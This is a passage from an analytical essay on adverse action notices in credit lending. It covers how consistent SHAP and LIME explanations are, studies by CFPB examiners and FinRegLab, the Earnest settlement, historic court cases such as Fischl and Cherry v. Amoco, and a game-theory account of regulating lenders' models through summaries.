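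In its 2022 circular on complex models, the CFPB told lenders to validate the accuracy of their explanation methods. Blattner and Spiess observed that it did not say how, and the agency has since withdrawn the circular. A lender can therefore choose its own test. For the logistic regression in the study, a lender using LIME could report the perturbation result and one using SHAP could report the look-alike result, and each would have evidence that its method was better.

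### Do different tools give the same reasons?

The study also compared the lists two lenders would produce if they used the same model and the same applicant's file but explained the refusal with different tools. With the complex model, the lists share an average of 1.8 features out of four if both lenders rank by raw Shapley values, and 0.3 if both use LIME. With the logistic regression, the figures are 2.4 and 1.1.

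Some of this disagreement is superficial, because one tool might list the change in all card balances and another the change in store card balances. The researchers therefore grouped the features into broader categories and compared the lists again. They reported that this resolved most of the disagreement among the better tools, but the result depends heavily on the grouping. The Shapley lists for complex models shared 2.3 items out of four with 14 categories, such as "credit utilisation" and "age of account", and 2.1 with 56 finer categories. They shared 3.1 only when the researchers sorted the features by type of loan, which left just four categories. Even LIME's lists shared 2.4 items with that grouping. The 14 categories look more like the reason codes lenders use, and with those the better tools still differed on nearly half of the list.

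Newer tests mostly support ranking SHAP above LIME. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that SHAP was generally more stable across its datasets, but suggests that no method will be best everywhere. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark that includes a credit dataset, found no method that was best under all conditions. The original project's policy summary, FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), likewise reported that some techniques were reliable but none was best for every regulatory task.

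The two methods also continue to disagree. For the credit-risk models in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but home ownership, which LIME ranked first, was eleventh under SHAP. These rankings are for the model as a whole, not for individual refusals, where a notice has room for only about four items.

Evidence that SHAP can give different reasons for the same decision is more damaging to the 2023 result. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the applicant fixed and repeated the calculation with different random comparison samples of 100 people, a sample size common in the software's own tutorials. For one refusal in a German lending dataset, the first run ranked loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, checking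 account status and credit history highest. The reasons differed even though the model predicted with high confidence that the applicant was a bad risk.

The researchers chose that case as an illustration, but they also found substantial changes in the leading features across several datasets and model types, including for other confident predictions. The FinRegLab study compared tools with each other and did not report repeat runs, so its good results for Shapley values don't show how much a second run would have changed the lists.

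The finding may not apply directly to notices, because Hwang and colleagues ranked features by the size of their contribution in either direction, a kind of ranking that did worse in the FinRegLab study. A lender can also avoid the variation by using the same comparison group every time, or reduce it by using a larger one. Either step makes the reasons more repeatable, but not necessarily right. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random samples with a small set of typical profiles, the results varied less from run to run but could differ sharply from those based on the full training data.

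Retraining a model can also change its reasons. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained a model of credit card default 100 times. The customer's credit limit was the most important feature in 96 of the models and second in the other four. Features in the middle of the ranking varied much more in rank, and one took 25 different positions, from 15th to 61st. These rankings are averages over all customers, but they suggest that the first reason on a notice is less likely to change with retraining than the fourth.

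Some disagreement comes from the models rather than the explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) made 93,510 comparisons, across 24 datasets, between pairs of models that made the same predictions. In 35.4 per cent of them, the models' Shapley values ranked the features very differently (a rank correlation below 0.5), mostly when one model used decision trees and the other was linear. The FinRegLab study found something similar for refused applicants. With raw Shapley values, the lists for the logistic regression and the boosted trees shared only one feature in four.

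Both lists of reasons could be faithful, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways. A linear model, for instance, cannot represent an interaction between features, so it has to spread the interaction's effect over several features. A lender choosing between two models that make the same decisions is therefore also choosing which reasons its applicants will receive. If it picks the model whose reasons look better in a letter, the duty to give reasons has changed the model without changing any decisions.

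### A path to approval within a year

The FinRegLab study had a second task, which goes beyond what American law requires. The companies had to find changes that would get each of the 3,000 applicants approved within 12 months, ideally no more than four changes per person. The researchers told the companies which features could change in a year, in which direction, and typically by how much.

| Model | Average number of changes proposed | Applicants approved after the changes |
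|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% |

The averages don't show the trade-off between getting applicants approved and keeping plans short. For the boosted trees, the most successful company got 98 per cent of applicants approved, but its plans had 235 changes on average. The least successful kept to four changes and got 7 per cent approved. Many of the proposed changes were also unrealistically large. A quarter of those for the boosted trees, and 43 per cent of those for the large neural network, were bigger than any the researchers had observed over 12 months.

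Some of the 235 changes would happen together, since paying down one card alters many balance and utilisation features. The companies had no information about which features move together, so the table may make approval look harder than it is. It could also make approval look easier, because someone who pays off a card with a personal loan improves some features and worsens others.

The proposed changes overlapped little with the reasons for refusal. For the complex models, a company's plan typically included one of the four features it had listed as reasons for the same applicant's refusal, and for more than a third of applicants it included none. For the boosted trees, different companies' plans had no features in common for 88 per cent of applicants. Faithfully explaining why a model refused someone is therefore a different task from planning how that person could get approved, and a tool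 that is good at one may be poor at the other.

### What the study could not test

The models were less refined than those that lenders use, the data ended in 2017, and the refused applicants were a random draw that included many with no realistic chance of approval. Results might differ for people just short of the cut-off, who have the most to gain from a good notice. The boosted trees also selected the 3,000 applicants for every test, so the logistic regression would have accepted some of them from the start.

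Without knowing the true reasons, the researchers could show that one tool was better than another, or better than chance, but not that any list of reasons was correct. Sudjianto and Burakov ran a simulation in which they knew the true formula. The top two groups of features under the fitted model overlapped with the top two under the formula 94 per cent of the time. With only six groups, they could compute the Shapley values exactly, so this result shows how well the model had learned what drives default, not how accurate approximate Shapley values would be.

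The largest gap is that the study did not test the notices applicants receive. It tested lists of features, because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide some feature names from the companies and few of the companies offered a service for turning features into reason codes. A lender still has to translate such a list into phrases, and even an exact calculation may not be enough to choose the right one. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, credit limit, balance and utilisation formed a single group. A large contribution from that group could mean that the applicant owes too much or that their limit is too low, and the Shapley value is the same in both cases.

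## What have regulators and courts found when they checked the reasons?

Regulators and courts can examine the reasons that lenders gave to real applicants, which the FinRegLab study could not do. Since the 1970s they have found lenders that gave no reasons, vague reasons and wrong reasons. But courts have mostly judged the wording of notices, and regulators have mostly judged the procedures behind them. There is little sign that either has recalculated an applicant's reasons to see whether the lender picked the right ones. Lenders caught sending bad notices have usually had to pay a penalty or send better notices, but not reconsider the refusals.

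### Untested reasons at auto lenders

The CFPB's examiners can inspect a lender's systems and direct it to change them without going to court. *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes recent examinations of car lenders. Some of their scoring models used more than a thousand variables. Examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied with the law, and had not validated that their process for selecting reasons produced accurate results.

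The CFPB found a lack of evidence that the reasons were accurate, and did not report that any applicant had received a false one. A lender that never tested its method might have been sending accurate reasons, but neither the lender nor its applicants could have known.

The examiners told the lenders to test and validate their methods. The lenders revised their procedures and sent in reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing in January 2025. The CFPB did not say which tests the lenders used, which matters because a method can pass one reasonable test of accuracy and fail another. It also did not mention corrected notices or new reviews of applications already refused. The number of lenders is unclear because the CFPB protects their identities by writing "institutions" even when a finding may concern only one.

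In these examinations, the duty to give reasons changed how lenders chose and documented the reasons. The examiners also told auto lenders to change how they built their models, but they did so to enforce the ban on discrimination, which would have applied even if the lenders had never sent a notice. The lenders had kept any variable that seemed to improve accuracy, without measuring how much it helped, even where it might have predicted an applicant's race or another protected characteristic. The examiners directed them to review variables before using them and to look for less discriminatory models.

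### How examiners found disparities at card lenders

In the same report, examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants for credit cards fared worse than white applicants in both credit decisions and pricing. The lenders' scoring models contributed to the disparities in several card products.

The examiners then built alternative models using open-source software that adjusts a model to reduce disparities. They kept each lender's type of algorithm and credit strategy to make the comparison fair. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. They told the lenders to search for such models themselves, and the lenders began setting up processes to do so.

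The CFPB does not mention the notices as a source of any of this, and it is hard to see how they could have been. A notice lists a few factors for one applicant. "High credit card balances" could be an accurate reason in every notice a lender sends, even if the model refuses far more Black applicants than white applicants who are equally likely to repay. Finding a disparity requires comparing many decisions, and showing that the lender could have avoided it requires building another model, neither of which a refused applicant can do.

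In an earlier discrimination case, in 1999, the Department of Justice accused Associates National Bank, a credit card bank in Delaware, of holding Hispanic borrowers to stricter standards than others. This case also started with a routine examination, after which the bank's federal regulator provided the evidence, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Associates National Bank*.

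### Earnest and the missing menu items

The most detailed account of how reasons go wrong inside a lender comes from a Massachusetts settlement. In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the state's attorney general, who announced the deal in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The settlement, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations. Earnest denied them and denied breaking any law, and no court has ruled on them.

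Earnest's models used several facts about an applicant's education, including the type of degree, the school's rank and its "cohort default rate", which measures how often loans associated with that school default. When employees manually refused an application, they picked one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The attorney general alleged that versions of this menu lacked some of the educational variables, and that employees who could not find the real reason chose another from the list.

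Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. According to the allegations, this model sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee with no insight into the scoring model then had to work out why it had rejected the application.

A lender can have reasons that are faithful to its model and still fail to convey them when it puts them into words. Comparing Earnest's menu of reasons with the list of the model's inputs would have revealed the gap, and Shapley values would not have fixed it. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans even began as a scorecard with variables and weights chosen by people, which is the kind of model whose reasons are easiest to compute.

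The attorney general also alleged that Earnest's use of the omitted variable, the cohort default rate, was discriminatory because it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white applicants. If a notice had named the default rate at their college, applicants could have questioned its use, whereas a substitute reason would have directed them to a different factor. The attorney general did not allege that Earnest left the variable off the menu to conceal it.

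The settlement goes further than a typical order about notices. Earnest must adopt methods to ensure its lending models are interpretable, and must be able to validate each reason on every notice. It may not use school rank or the cohort default rate in any model, and it must drop a rule that automatically refused non-citizens without a green card.

Only part of the settlement is evidence that the duty to give reasons constrains models. The requirement for interpretable models appears among the safeguards for notices, which connects the duty to the choice of model. The ban on using the cohort default rate addresses alleged discrimination, and Earnest had already removed that variable from its refinancing model in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement.

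The settlement guarantees little to applicants whom Earnest had already refused. The attorney general may spend the $2.5 million on payments to consumers but does not have to. The settlement does not require Earnest to correct old notices or reconsider old applications.

### Which phrases are specific enough?

Few refused applicants have sued over their notices, and the courts that heard them disagreed about how much a lender must explain.

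| Reason given | Case | Specific enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The credit bureau had "little or no definitive information" | *Carroll v. Exxon* (1977) | No |
| Too few points in the scoring system | *O'Quinn v. Diners Club* (1978) | No |
| "Credit references are insufficient" | *Fischl v. GMAC* (1983) | No |
| "Due to past payment record" | *O'Dowd v. South Central Bell* (1984) | Yes |
| "Type of bank accounts" and "type of credit references" | *Higgins v. J.C. Penney* (1986) | Yes, on "a close question" |

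Terry Fischl wanted to borrow $12,000 towards a $15,000 BMW. General Motors' finance company, GMAC, refused because his credit history was short and he had never kept up monthly payments as large as the car would require. Its letter gave the reason as "credit references are insufficient". GMAC had used a credit report, but it marked "inapplicable" on the part of the letter meant to disclose this. The report wrongly listed one of his two current jobs as past employment and a Sears account in good standing as a mere inquiry.

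In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled that GMAC had broken the law because its stated reason for denying Fischl credit was misleading or "at best excessively vague". A GMAC employee had admitted at trial that the reason could mean many things, and Fischl could not have used it to improve his application, correct his file or guard against discrimination. GMAC had relied on the sample reasons in Regulation B, which included the very similar "insufficient credit references", but the court held that using a sample reason did not protect a lender whose actual reasons were different. It also held that the better explanation GMAC staff gave Fischl by telephone did not make up for the inadequate written notice.

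Three years later, a federal district court in Missouri declined to follow that decision. Sara Higgins had applied for a store card from J.C. Penney, which wrote back that her score was too low and listed three factors: her "credit bureau/delinquent history", her "type of bank accounts" and her "type of credit references". She had a savings account but no checking account, and she had no major bank or gas card. Penney's system counted both facts against her, but the letter did not explain that.

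In *Higgins v. JC Penney, Inc* (1986), the judge accepted all three of Penney's reasons. He relied on the rule that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and thought *Fischl* contradicted that rule. He reasoned that Higgins knew she had only a savings account, so "type of bank accounts" pointed her to the right subject. But he wrote that without the regulations he would probably have ruled for her, and that Penney should consider changing its practices.

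The Missouri ruling fits the regulation's text better than the Fifth Circuit's, because the Fifth Circuit quoted the same "how or why" rule without explaining how it could demand more. But the Missouri judge conceded that the reasons, viewed in the abstract, were arguably too uninformative to meet Congress's intent. Higgins would have known exactly what to change if the stated reason had been "no checking account."

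The judge's treatment of the late payments is also hard to reconcile with the hope that notices let people contest decisions. Higgins wrote to Penney twice to dispute that she had a history of late payments, and the judge took those letters as a sign that the reason had been specific enough for her to investigate. The notice had told her what to dispute, but Penney answered both letters with the same form letter, which added little.

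Neither court tested whether the reasons matched a model. At GMAC, a credit supervisor had made the decision using his own judgment. Penney did use a scoring system, but the parties agreed on the facts, and the judge assumed that the three factors had hurt her score most.

Regulators gave lenders more guidance on how to choose the factors. Rohner reported that the mail-order company Alden's settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1978 and agreed to disclose the four characteristics on which an applicant fell the most points short of the maximum. A settlement with Federated Department Stores later that year adopted the same formula. The settlements bound only the companies that signed them, but lenders that still compare applicants with the maximum can cite them as precedent.

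Under the Alden's formula, a lender could refuse a customer for being a carpenter who lives in an apartment, has two department store cards and drives a large car. Rohner wondered how long courts or Congress would tolerate such results. If *Higgins* is a guide, a court might well have accepted the refusal.

### A reason that led to a ZIP code

The clearest example of a notice that pointed to possible discrimination is a refusal letter from the oil company Amoco.

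The letter's recipient, a white woman named Cherry who lived in a mostly non-white part of Atlanta, had applied for a gasoline credit card. The letter listed three reasons: "level of income", "type of bank references" and Amoco's "previous credit experience in your immediate geographical area". She sued in 1978, arguing that the third reason was racial discrimination in a segregated city. Amoco replied that a white applicant could not bring such a claim, but the court disagreed in *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co* (1979).

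The trial revealed that Amoco's computer scored 38 factors, including a rating from 1 to 5 for the applicant's ZIP code, based on how often customers there had fallen behind on payments. Cherry's ZIP code was rated 1, the worst. Nobody disputed that Amoco would have given her the card if she had lived in an area rated 3 or higher and everything else had been the same. The letter had led her to a factor that changed the outcome, but she had to sue to find that out.

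She lost anyway, in *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co* (1980). Her expert had shown that Amoco refused more people in areas with larger non-white populations. The judge found that this analysis tested all 38 factors together, not the ZIP code rating alone, and that it used each area's population in place of its applicants. Data on applicants' race would have been hard to get, since the rules barred lenders from asking about race except for home loans. The judge looked at the map herself and found no distinct racial pattern, because 60 per cent of the people in the low-rated Atlanta areas were white.

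The FTC had more success with Amoco that year. The company agreed to pay $200,000 and stop using ZIP codes, and the 30,000 to 50,000 people it had refused could become eligible for accounts, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the Record (2)*. The FTC's press release, *Amoco to settle discrimination charges*, adds that qualified consumers would be offered credit.

So a factor that Amoco had to disclose did disappear from its model. It is uncertain how much the notice contributed to this. The government knew about the factor from Cherry's lawsuit, in which the Department of Justice had filed a brief on her side, but the FTC may have started its own investigation for other reasons. Someone in Cherry's position today would face a harder case, because Regulation B no longer recognises claims based on a factor's effects.

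Other discriminatory rules would be very hard to detect from a notice. Alden's also agreed, without admitting a violation, to stop automatically refusing waitresses, a policy it did not apply to waiters. "Occupation" would have been an accurate reason for refusing a waitress, but she could not have learned from it that a waiter might be approved.

### Does a bad notice reopen the decision?

A lender that breaks the Act may owe actual damages for financial losses, harm to credit reputation, and mental anguish or embarrassment, as the Fifth Circuit explained in Fischl's case. A court can award punitive damages even without proof of actual harm if the lender acted maliciously or with reckless disregard for the law. Applicants now have five years to sue, up from two, a change that appears in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011).

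Applicants who sue may recover too little to justify the effort. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act sets no minimum award, whereas the Truth in Lending Act, which covers disclosure of loan costs, guaranteed successful plaintiffs at least $100 when Rohner wrote. He thought this was one reason the Truth in Lending Act had produced a great many lawsuits and the newer Equal Credit Opportunity Act only a handful. In *O'Quinn v. Diners Club*, the applicant proved a violation and received legal costs and fees but no damages. Fischl had found a cheaper loan at a local bank shortly after GMAC refused him. The appeals court sent his case back for the lower court to decide damages, without saying whether he should get any.

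None of these courts ordered a lender to reconsider an application because the notice was defective. A court could perhaps do so, since the Act allows remedies other than money, but a defective notice does not mean the refusal was wrong. GMAC had a reason for refusing Fischl and would probably still have refused him if its letter had been clear. A clear letter might have led him to the errors in his credit report, but nobody knows whether GMAC would have lent to him after he corrected them.

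Settlements with regulators follow a similar pattern.

| Company | Main allegation | Payment | Change to notices | Change to decisions or models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery Ward (1979) | Vague, wrong or missing reasons | $175,000 | Proper notices for past refusals | No more ZIP codes or similar factors |
| Amoco (1980) | Discrimination | $200,000 | None reported | No more ZIP codes; credit offered to qualified applicants it had refused |
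| J.C. Penney (1996) | Wrong or missing reasons | $225,000 | Proper notices for past refusals | None |
| Earnest (2025) | Discrimination; wrong or vague reasons | $2.5 million | Validated reasons in future | Interpretable models; two school variables banned |

Of the four, only the Amoco settlement offered credit to people the company had refused, and that case concerned discrimination. This matches guidelines that five banking regulators proposed in 1978. As Rohner described them, a lender might have to re-evaluate applications it had judged under a discriminatory policy.

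Ten years after a judge advised Penney to consider changing its practices, the FTC charged that the company had given many applicants no reasons for refusal and others the wrong ones. Under the settlement, Penney had to send proper notices to anyone refused a card since the start of 1995 who was still owed one, but it did not have to reconsider their applications. The director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said that such failures deny "millions of consumers" their right to learn how credit approval works. If even one million of those consumers were Penney applicants, the company's penalty came to less than 23 cents each. The penalty for Bonlar Loan, a small Chicago lender, for failing to send refusal notices was $40,000, according to the FTC.

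The Montgomery Ward case is the best example of a complaint about notices changing a model. According to the Department of Justice's *The Attorney General's Report to Congress* (1980), the retailer had allegedly cited factors that its evaluation did not use and omitted others that it did. The report describes only notice violations and does not explain why the settlement also banned ZIP codes from future evaluations. The department was separately arguing in Cherry's case that ZIP codes could be discriminatory, so it may have used the complaint about notices to remove a factor it already opposed.

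### How often does anyone check?

All three lawsuits that the Department of Justice filed under the Act in 1979 included a claim about missing or faulty notices. One was against Beneficial Corporation, which processed about four million loan applications a year. But the department received complaints or other information about only 135 creditors in 1979, up from 124 in 1978. It was concerned that the number was so low because other agencies' findings suggested that many lenders were breaking the law. There had also been almost no class actions.

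Recent counts are also low. In 2024 the CFPB resolved three public enforcement actions on fair lending and referred four matters to the Department of Justice, according to Orrick's *CFPB's 2024 fair lending report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight* (2026). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many smaller banks, lists the laws its examiners most often find violated. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), the Truth in Lending Act came first in 2025 with 462 violations, and a law on mortgage data came fifth with 72. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act was not in the top five, so it presumably had no more than 72 violations, counting discrimination and notices together.

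These figures measure different things and cannot show whether notices have improved. Low counts are also hard to interpret. Applicants can rarely tell that a reason is wrong, and an examiner who checks only whether a notice arrived on time and listed specific reasons would miss a faulty method for choosing them.

Federal checks have become less frequent since the January 2025 report. The CFPB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Performance Report* (2026) describes cutting examinations by at least half and concentrating on banks and similar institutions, which leaves less attention for nonbank car lenders. The agency closed about 40 per cent of its pending investigations, including some involving students, a market it no longer prioritizes. A case like Earnest's is now more likely to come from a state.

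The CFPB has also closed all examinations and investigations that relied on disparate impact, and Orrick reports that the agency now looks for "direct evidence of intentional racial discrimination and identified victims". The disparities at the card lenders were found through statistical comparisons, which would not meet that standard on their own. A notice would rarely meet it either, unless the lender listed race as a reason.

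However, the CFPB is now checking whether financial institutions comply with the notice requirements as part of its work on "debanking", the practice of denying people financial services because of their political or religious views or their lawful business. It is acting under an executive order from President Trump and has set up a task force that works with the Department of Justice.

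## In theory, when can a partial description of a model limit its owner?

Examiners uncovered the disparities at card lenders by building rival models, which takes more access and expertise than many overseers have. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) examines how much a regulator could limit a lender using only a short description of its model. (Blattner and Spiess also ran the FinRegLab study.) The paper finds that a short description can limit the lender considerably, but in its theory the regulator sets what the description must show and can reject a model that fails, whereas a refused applicant with an adverse action notice can do neither.

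### The lender and the regulator

The theory is a game with two players. The lender builds a function *f* that turns an applicant's file *x* into a predicted chance of repayment. The outcome *y* is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. The lender wants accurate predictions, so its payoff is the average squared error with a minus sign:

$$U_L(f)=-E\bigl[(y-f(x))^2\bigr]$$

The regulator values accuracy too, but it also has an aim that the lender does not share. In one version of the game, it dislikes a gap between the average scores of majority and minority applicants:

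$$U_R(f)=U_L(f)-\lambda\,\bigl(E[f(x)\mid\text{majority}]-E[f(x)\mid\text{minority}]\bigr)$$

λ measures how much accuracy the regulator would give up to narrow the gap. In another version, the regulator cares only about how well the model predicts default in a downturn.

The regulator cannot examine the whole of the lender's model, *f*, either because it is too complex or because the lender keeps it secret. The regulator sees only a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables. This summary shows how the score moves on average with, say, late payments, and omits everything else.

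The regulator has two possible policies. It can allow only simple models, meaning linear formulas with a few variables, which it can read and dictate in full. Or it can allow any model whose summary has the coefficients the regulator requires.

### What a summary leaves free

This example is adapted from the paper, with invented figures. A lender scores each applicant's chance of repayment as a percentage. Half of the applicants have defaulted before, and in each half 30 per cent have a home-equity line, which lets them borrow against their house. In ordinary times applicants with one are more likely to repay, so the lender adds 6 points to their scores. The regulator expects them to do worse in a downturn and wants to deduct 4 points instead. The regulator's loss is the average squared difference between the lender's scores and the regulator's ideal scores.

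| Scores | No default, no line | No default, line | Past default, no line | Past default, line | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's ideal | 88 | 84 | 68 | 64 | 0 |
| Lender's ideal | 88 | 94 | 68 | 74 | 30 |
| Any model, with a summary by past default | 85 | 91 | 65 | 71 | 21 |
| Simple model using only past default | 86.8 | 86.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 3.4 |
| Any model, with a summary by home-equity line | 88 | 84 | 68 | 64 | 0 |

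If the summary covers only past default, it amounts to two averages, one for people who have defaulted and one for people who haven't. The regulator requires 86.8 and 66.8, the averages under its own ideal. The lender's averages are each 3 points higher. If large errors are disproportionately worse than small ones, the lender's best way to comply is to subtract 3 points from everyone's score.

The lender now passes the test exactly, but a home-equity line still earns 6 extra points. Applicants without one have lost 3 points, although the lender and the regulator had agreed on their scores.

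The same thing happens in general. Any model's scores can be split into the part that the summary captures and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the summary's variables. The squared error splits in the same way, so the regulator's demands about the first part do not affect the lender's best choice for the second. The lender's best response is therefore

$$\hat f(x)=x_S'\beta_R+r_L(x)$$

where *x*<sub>S</sub> stands for the variables in the summary, β<sub>R</sub> for the coefficients the regulator requires, and *r*<sub>L</sub> for the remainder of the lender's preferred model. The lender obeys the regulator on the part it can see and does as it likes with the rest.

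### When full transparency is worth its cost

If the regulator instead allows only a formula based on past default, it controls the scores completely. Ignoring the home-equity line discards information that both sides could use, but it also removes the bonus. The regulator's loss falls to 3.4, compared with 21 when it allows any model and sees a summary of the same variable.

A summary based on the home-equity line does better still. The regulator requires an average score of 74 for people with a line, and the lender's average is 84, so the lender takes 10 points off each of their scores. The result is the regulator's ideal, even though the summary leaves out past default, the factor that affects the score most.

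Write *f*<sub>L</sub> and *f*<sub>R</sub> for the lender's and the regulator's ideal models. Blattner and colleagues proved that a complex model with a summary on variables *S* is better for the regulator than a simple model on variables *T* exactly when

$$\min_\beta E\bigl[(f_L(x)-f_R(x)-x_S'\beta)^2\bigr]<\min_\beta E\bigl[(f_R(x)-x_T'\beta)^2\bigr]$$

The left side measures how much of the disagreement between the two players the summary misses, and the right side how much of the regulator's ideal model a simple formula misses. Full transparency is worthwhile when the disagreement is large and hard to describe, or when a simple formula predicts nearly as well as a complex one.

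The formula also shows that a summary should be targeted, using the variables that best describe the disagreement between the two sides. For a regulator concerned about a racial gap, these are the variables that best predict an applicant's group, not the ones that best predict repayment. Many explanation tools are designed to produce a general summary, which describes as much as possible of the model's average behaviour. In the example, a general summary would use past default, because that moves the lender's scores by 20 points and a home-equity line moves them by only 6, even though the two sides already agree about past default.

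Some differences of interest between a regulator and a lender don't call for a summary of the lender's model. For example, the regulator might agree with the lender about every applicant's chance of repaying but care more about rural borrowers. A sufficiently flexible model can be accurate for both rural and urban borrowers, while a simple formula has to compromise between them, so restricting the lender to simple models hurts both the regulator and the lender.

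### The test on credit bureau data

Blattner and colleagues then tested the policies on the files of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on more than 200,000 of these files, using 518 variables, to predict who would default within two years. The model did not use race or ethnicity, which they inferred from names and addresses to measure the gap. The summaries and the simple models each had five variables, and the hypothetical lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85 per cent.

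| Model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Gap in average scores (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no limits | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

Both summaries beat both simple models on approvals and accuracy, and the targeted summary almost eliminated the approval gap. (The paper's introduction describes a simple model as reducing the gap by only 1.0 point, but in the results 1.0 is the gap that remains under the regulator's simple model.)

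Most of the improvement came from the general summary, which used variables such as the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue. The targeted summary introduced others, including the average credit limit on the person's cards, which Blattner and colleagues thought might reflect unequal past access to credit.

The near-zero gap also depends on the 85 per cent cut-off. Average scores still differed by 4.0 points under the targeted summary, slightly more than under the regulator's simple model. A lender that used a different cut-off, or set interest rates from the scores, might treat the groups quite differently.

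The gain came with a substantial loss of accuracy for the lender. Giving everyone the same score would have produced an error of about 0.130, and under the targeted summary the lender lost roughly a quarter of its model's advantage over that crude method. The constrained model had an error of 0.1031, the same as a single commercial credit score. Under the regulator's simple model, the lender lost more than half of the advantage.

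But the simple models used only five variables. A linear regression on all 518 had an error of only 0.0959, so most of the simple models' loss in accuracy came from discarding variables rather than from using a simple formula. The researchers report that their results held with ten and twenty variables, but the comparison does not show that an ordinary scorecard with many more characteristics would do as badly.

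Targeting mattered even less when the regulator's concern was a downturn. Either summary reduced the error in a downturn from 0.178 to about 0.156, while the regulator's simple model reduced it only to 0.175. The variables that best predict default in general were also good at identifying the people whom the researchers assumed would default in a downturn.

The theory also assumes that the regulator knows as much about the data as the lender does, knows which model it would prefer, and can trust the summary it receives. A real regulator would have to estimate or check each of these.

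### Two models that send the same letters

An applicant who receives a notice has much less control than the regulator in this theory. The regulator chooses the variables, receives a summary that covers all applicants, and can block a model whose summary fails. A notice covers only one refusal, and approved applicants don't receive one. The lender chooses the reference profile and reason codes that produce the notice. The applicant can't block the model and usually has no other notices for comparison.

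A notice also omits the weights, which the regulator controls in the theory. Under the general summary in the credit bureau test, the lender had to reduce the coefficient on the share of accounts ever overdue from 0.256 to 0.143. Under Regulation B, "delinquent accounts" would be an acceptable reason with either weight.

Two invented scorecards show how much this can hide. Both use only length of credit history and utilisation, with a maximum of 140 points and a cut-off of 100. The lender has 200 applicants of two types.

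| Applicants | Scorecard A | Scorecard B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people with a one-year history and 60% utilisation | 35 + 70 = 105, approved | 20 + 60 = 80, refused |
| 100 people with a four-year history and 95% utilisation | 40 + 45 = 85, refused | 50 + 55 = 105, approved |
| Maximum | 55 + 85 = 140 | 65 + 75 = 140 |

Each scorecard refuses 100 people. All of them score at least 15 points below the maximum on each factor, so every notice lists "length of credit history" and "utilisation" as reasons, which Regulation B allows in any order. The two sets of notices have identical wording, and all the reasons are faithful.

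Now suppose that 80 of the people with a one-year history are recent immigrants, and 20 of those with a four-year history are. Under scorecard A, the lender refuses 20 of the 100 immigrants and 80 of the 100 other applicants. Under scorecard B, it refuses 80 of the immigrants and 20 of the others. The lender could switch from A to B and keep the wording of its letters the same.

A regulator that counted refusals by group would notice the difference immediately, and one that summarized scores by length of history would see much of it. Counting the reasons on the notices would not help. Even if the notices varied more, the count would resemble a general summary, because notices list the factors that lowered scores most rather than those that best distinguish one group from another.

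The letters do show that the lender uses these two factors. A lender that would be embarrassed to name a factor might drop it, though Amoco dropped ZIP codes only in a settlement. So if the duty to give reasons has constrained lenders' models, the effect should be easier to find in which factors lenders use than in how they weight them.

### Could applicants pool their notices?

Applicants who shared their letters could at least compare them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies what such a group could verify. It treats an explanation as a simple rule that is supposed to match the model for people similar to the applicant. To check the rule, the group needs to find other people it applies to and know what decisions they received.

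Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases needed grows as the rules become narrower, and with many features the rules are often extremely narrow. If an applicant's rule covers one person in a million, a group of 10,000 has only about a one per cent chance of including anyone else it covers. If the group includes no one else, it cannot tell a true explanation from an invented one. They concluded that in complex settings only an auditor with more access to the model could tell the two apart.

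The proof covers methods such as LIME but not Shapley values, which many lenders use, so it does not settle what a group could learn from those lenders' reasons. In practice, the group would probably have even less information than the researchers assumed. A notice lists a few factors without stating a rule or whom the rule covers, and the group would have to find approved applicants separately.

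### Explanations from an interested party

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that better access would not be enough to make explanations work. The paper distinguishes cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, in which the two sides want different things, such as when a bank refuses a loan to a customer who wants to challenge the refusal as discriminatory.

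An explanation helps that customer only if it is true. But Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decision generally has many plausible explanations, depending on how the bank builds and explains the model, and no single true one. In a German lending dataset with only 20 features, they found more than 100 different explanations for each person of the form "the decision would have been different if..."

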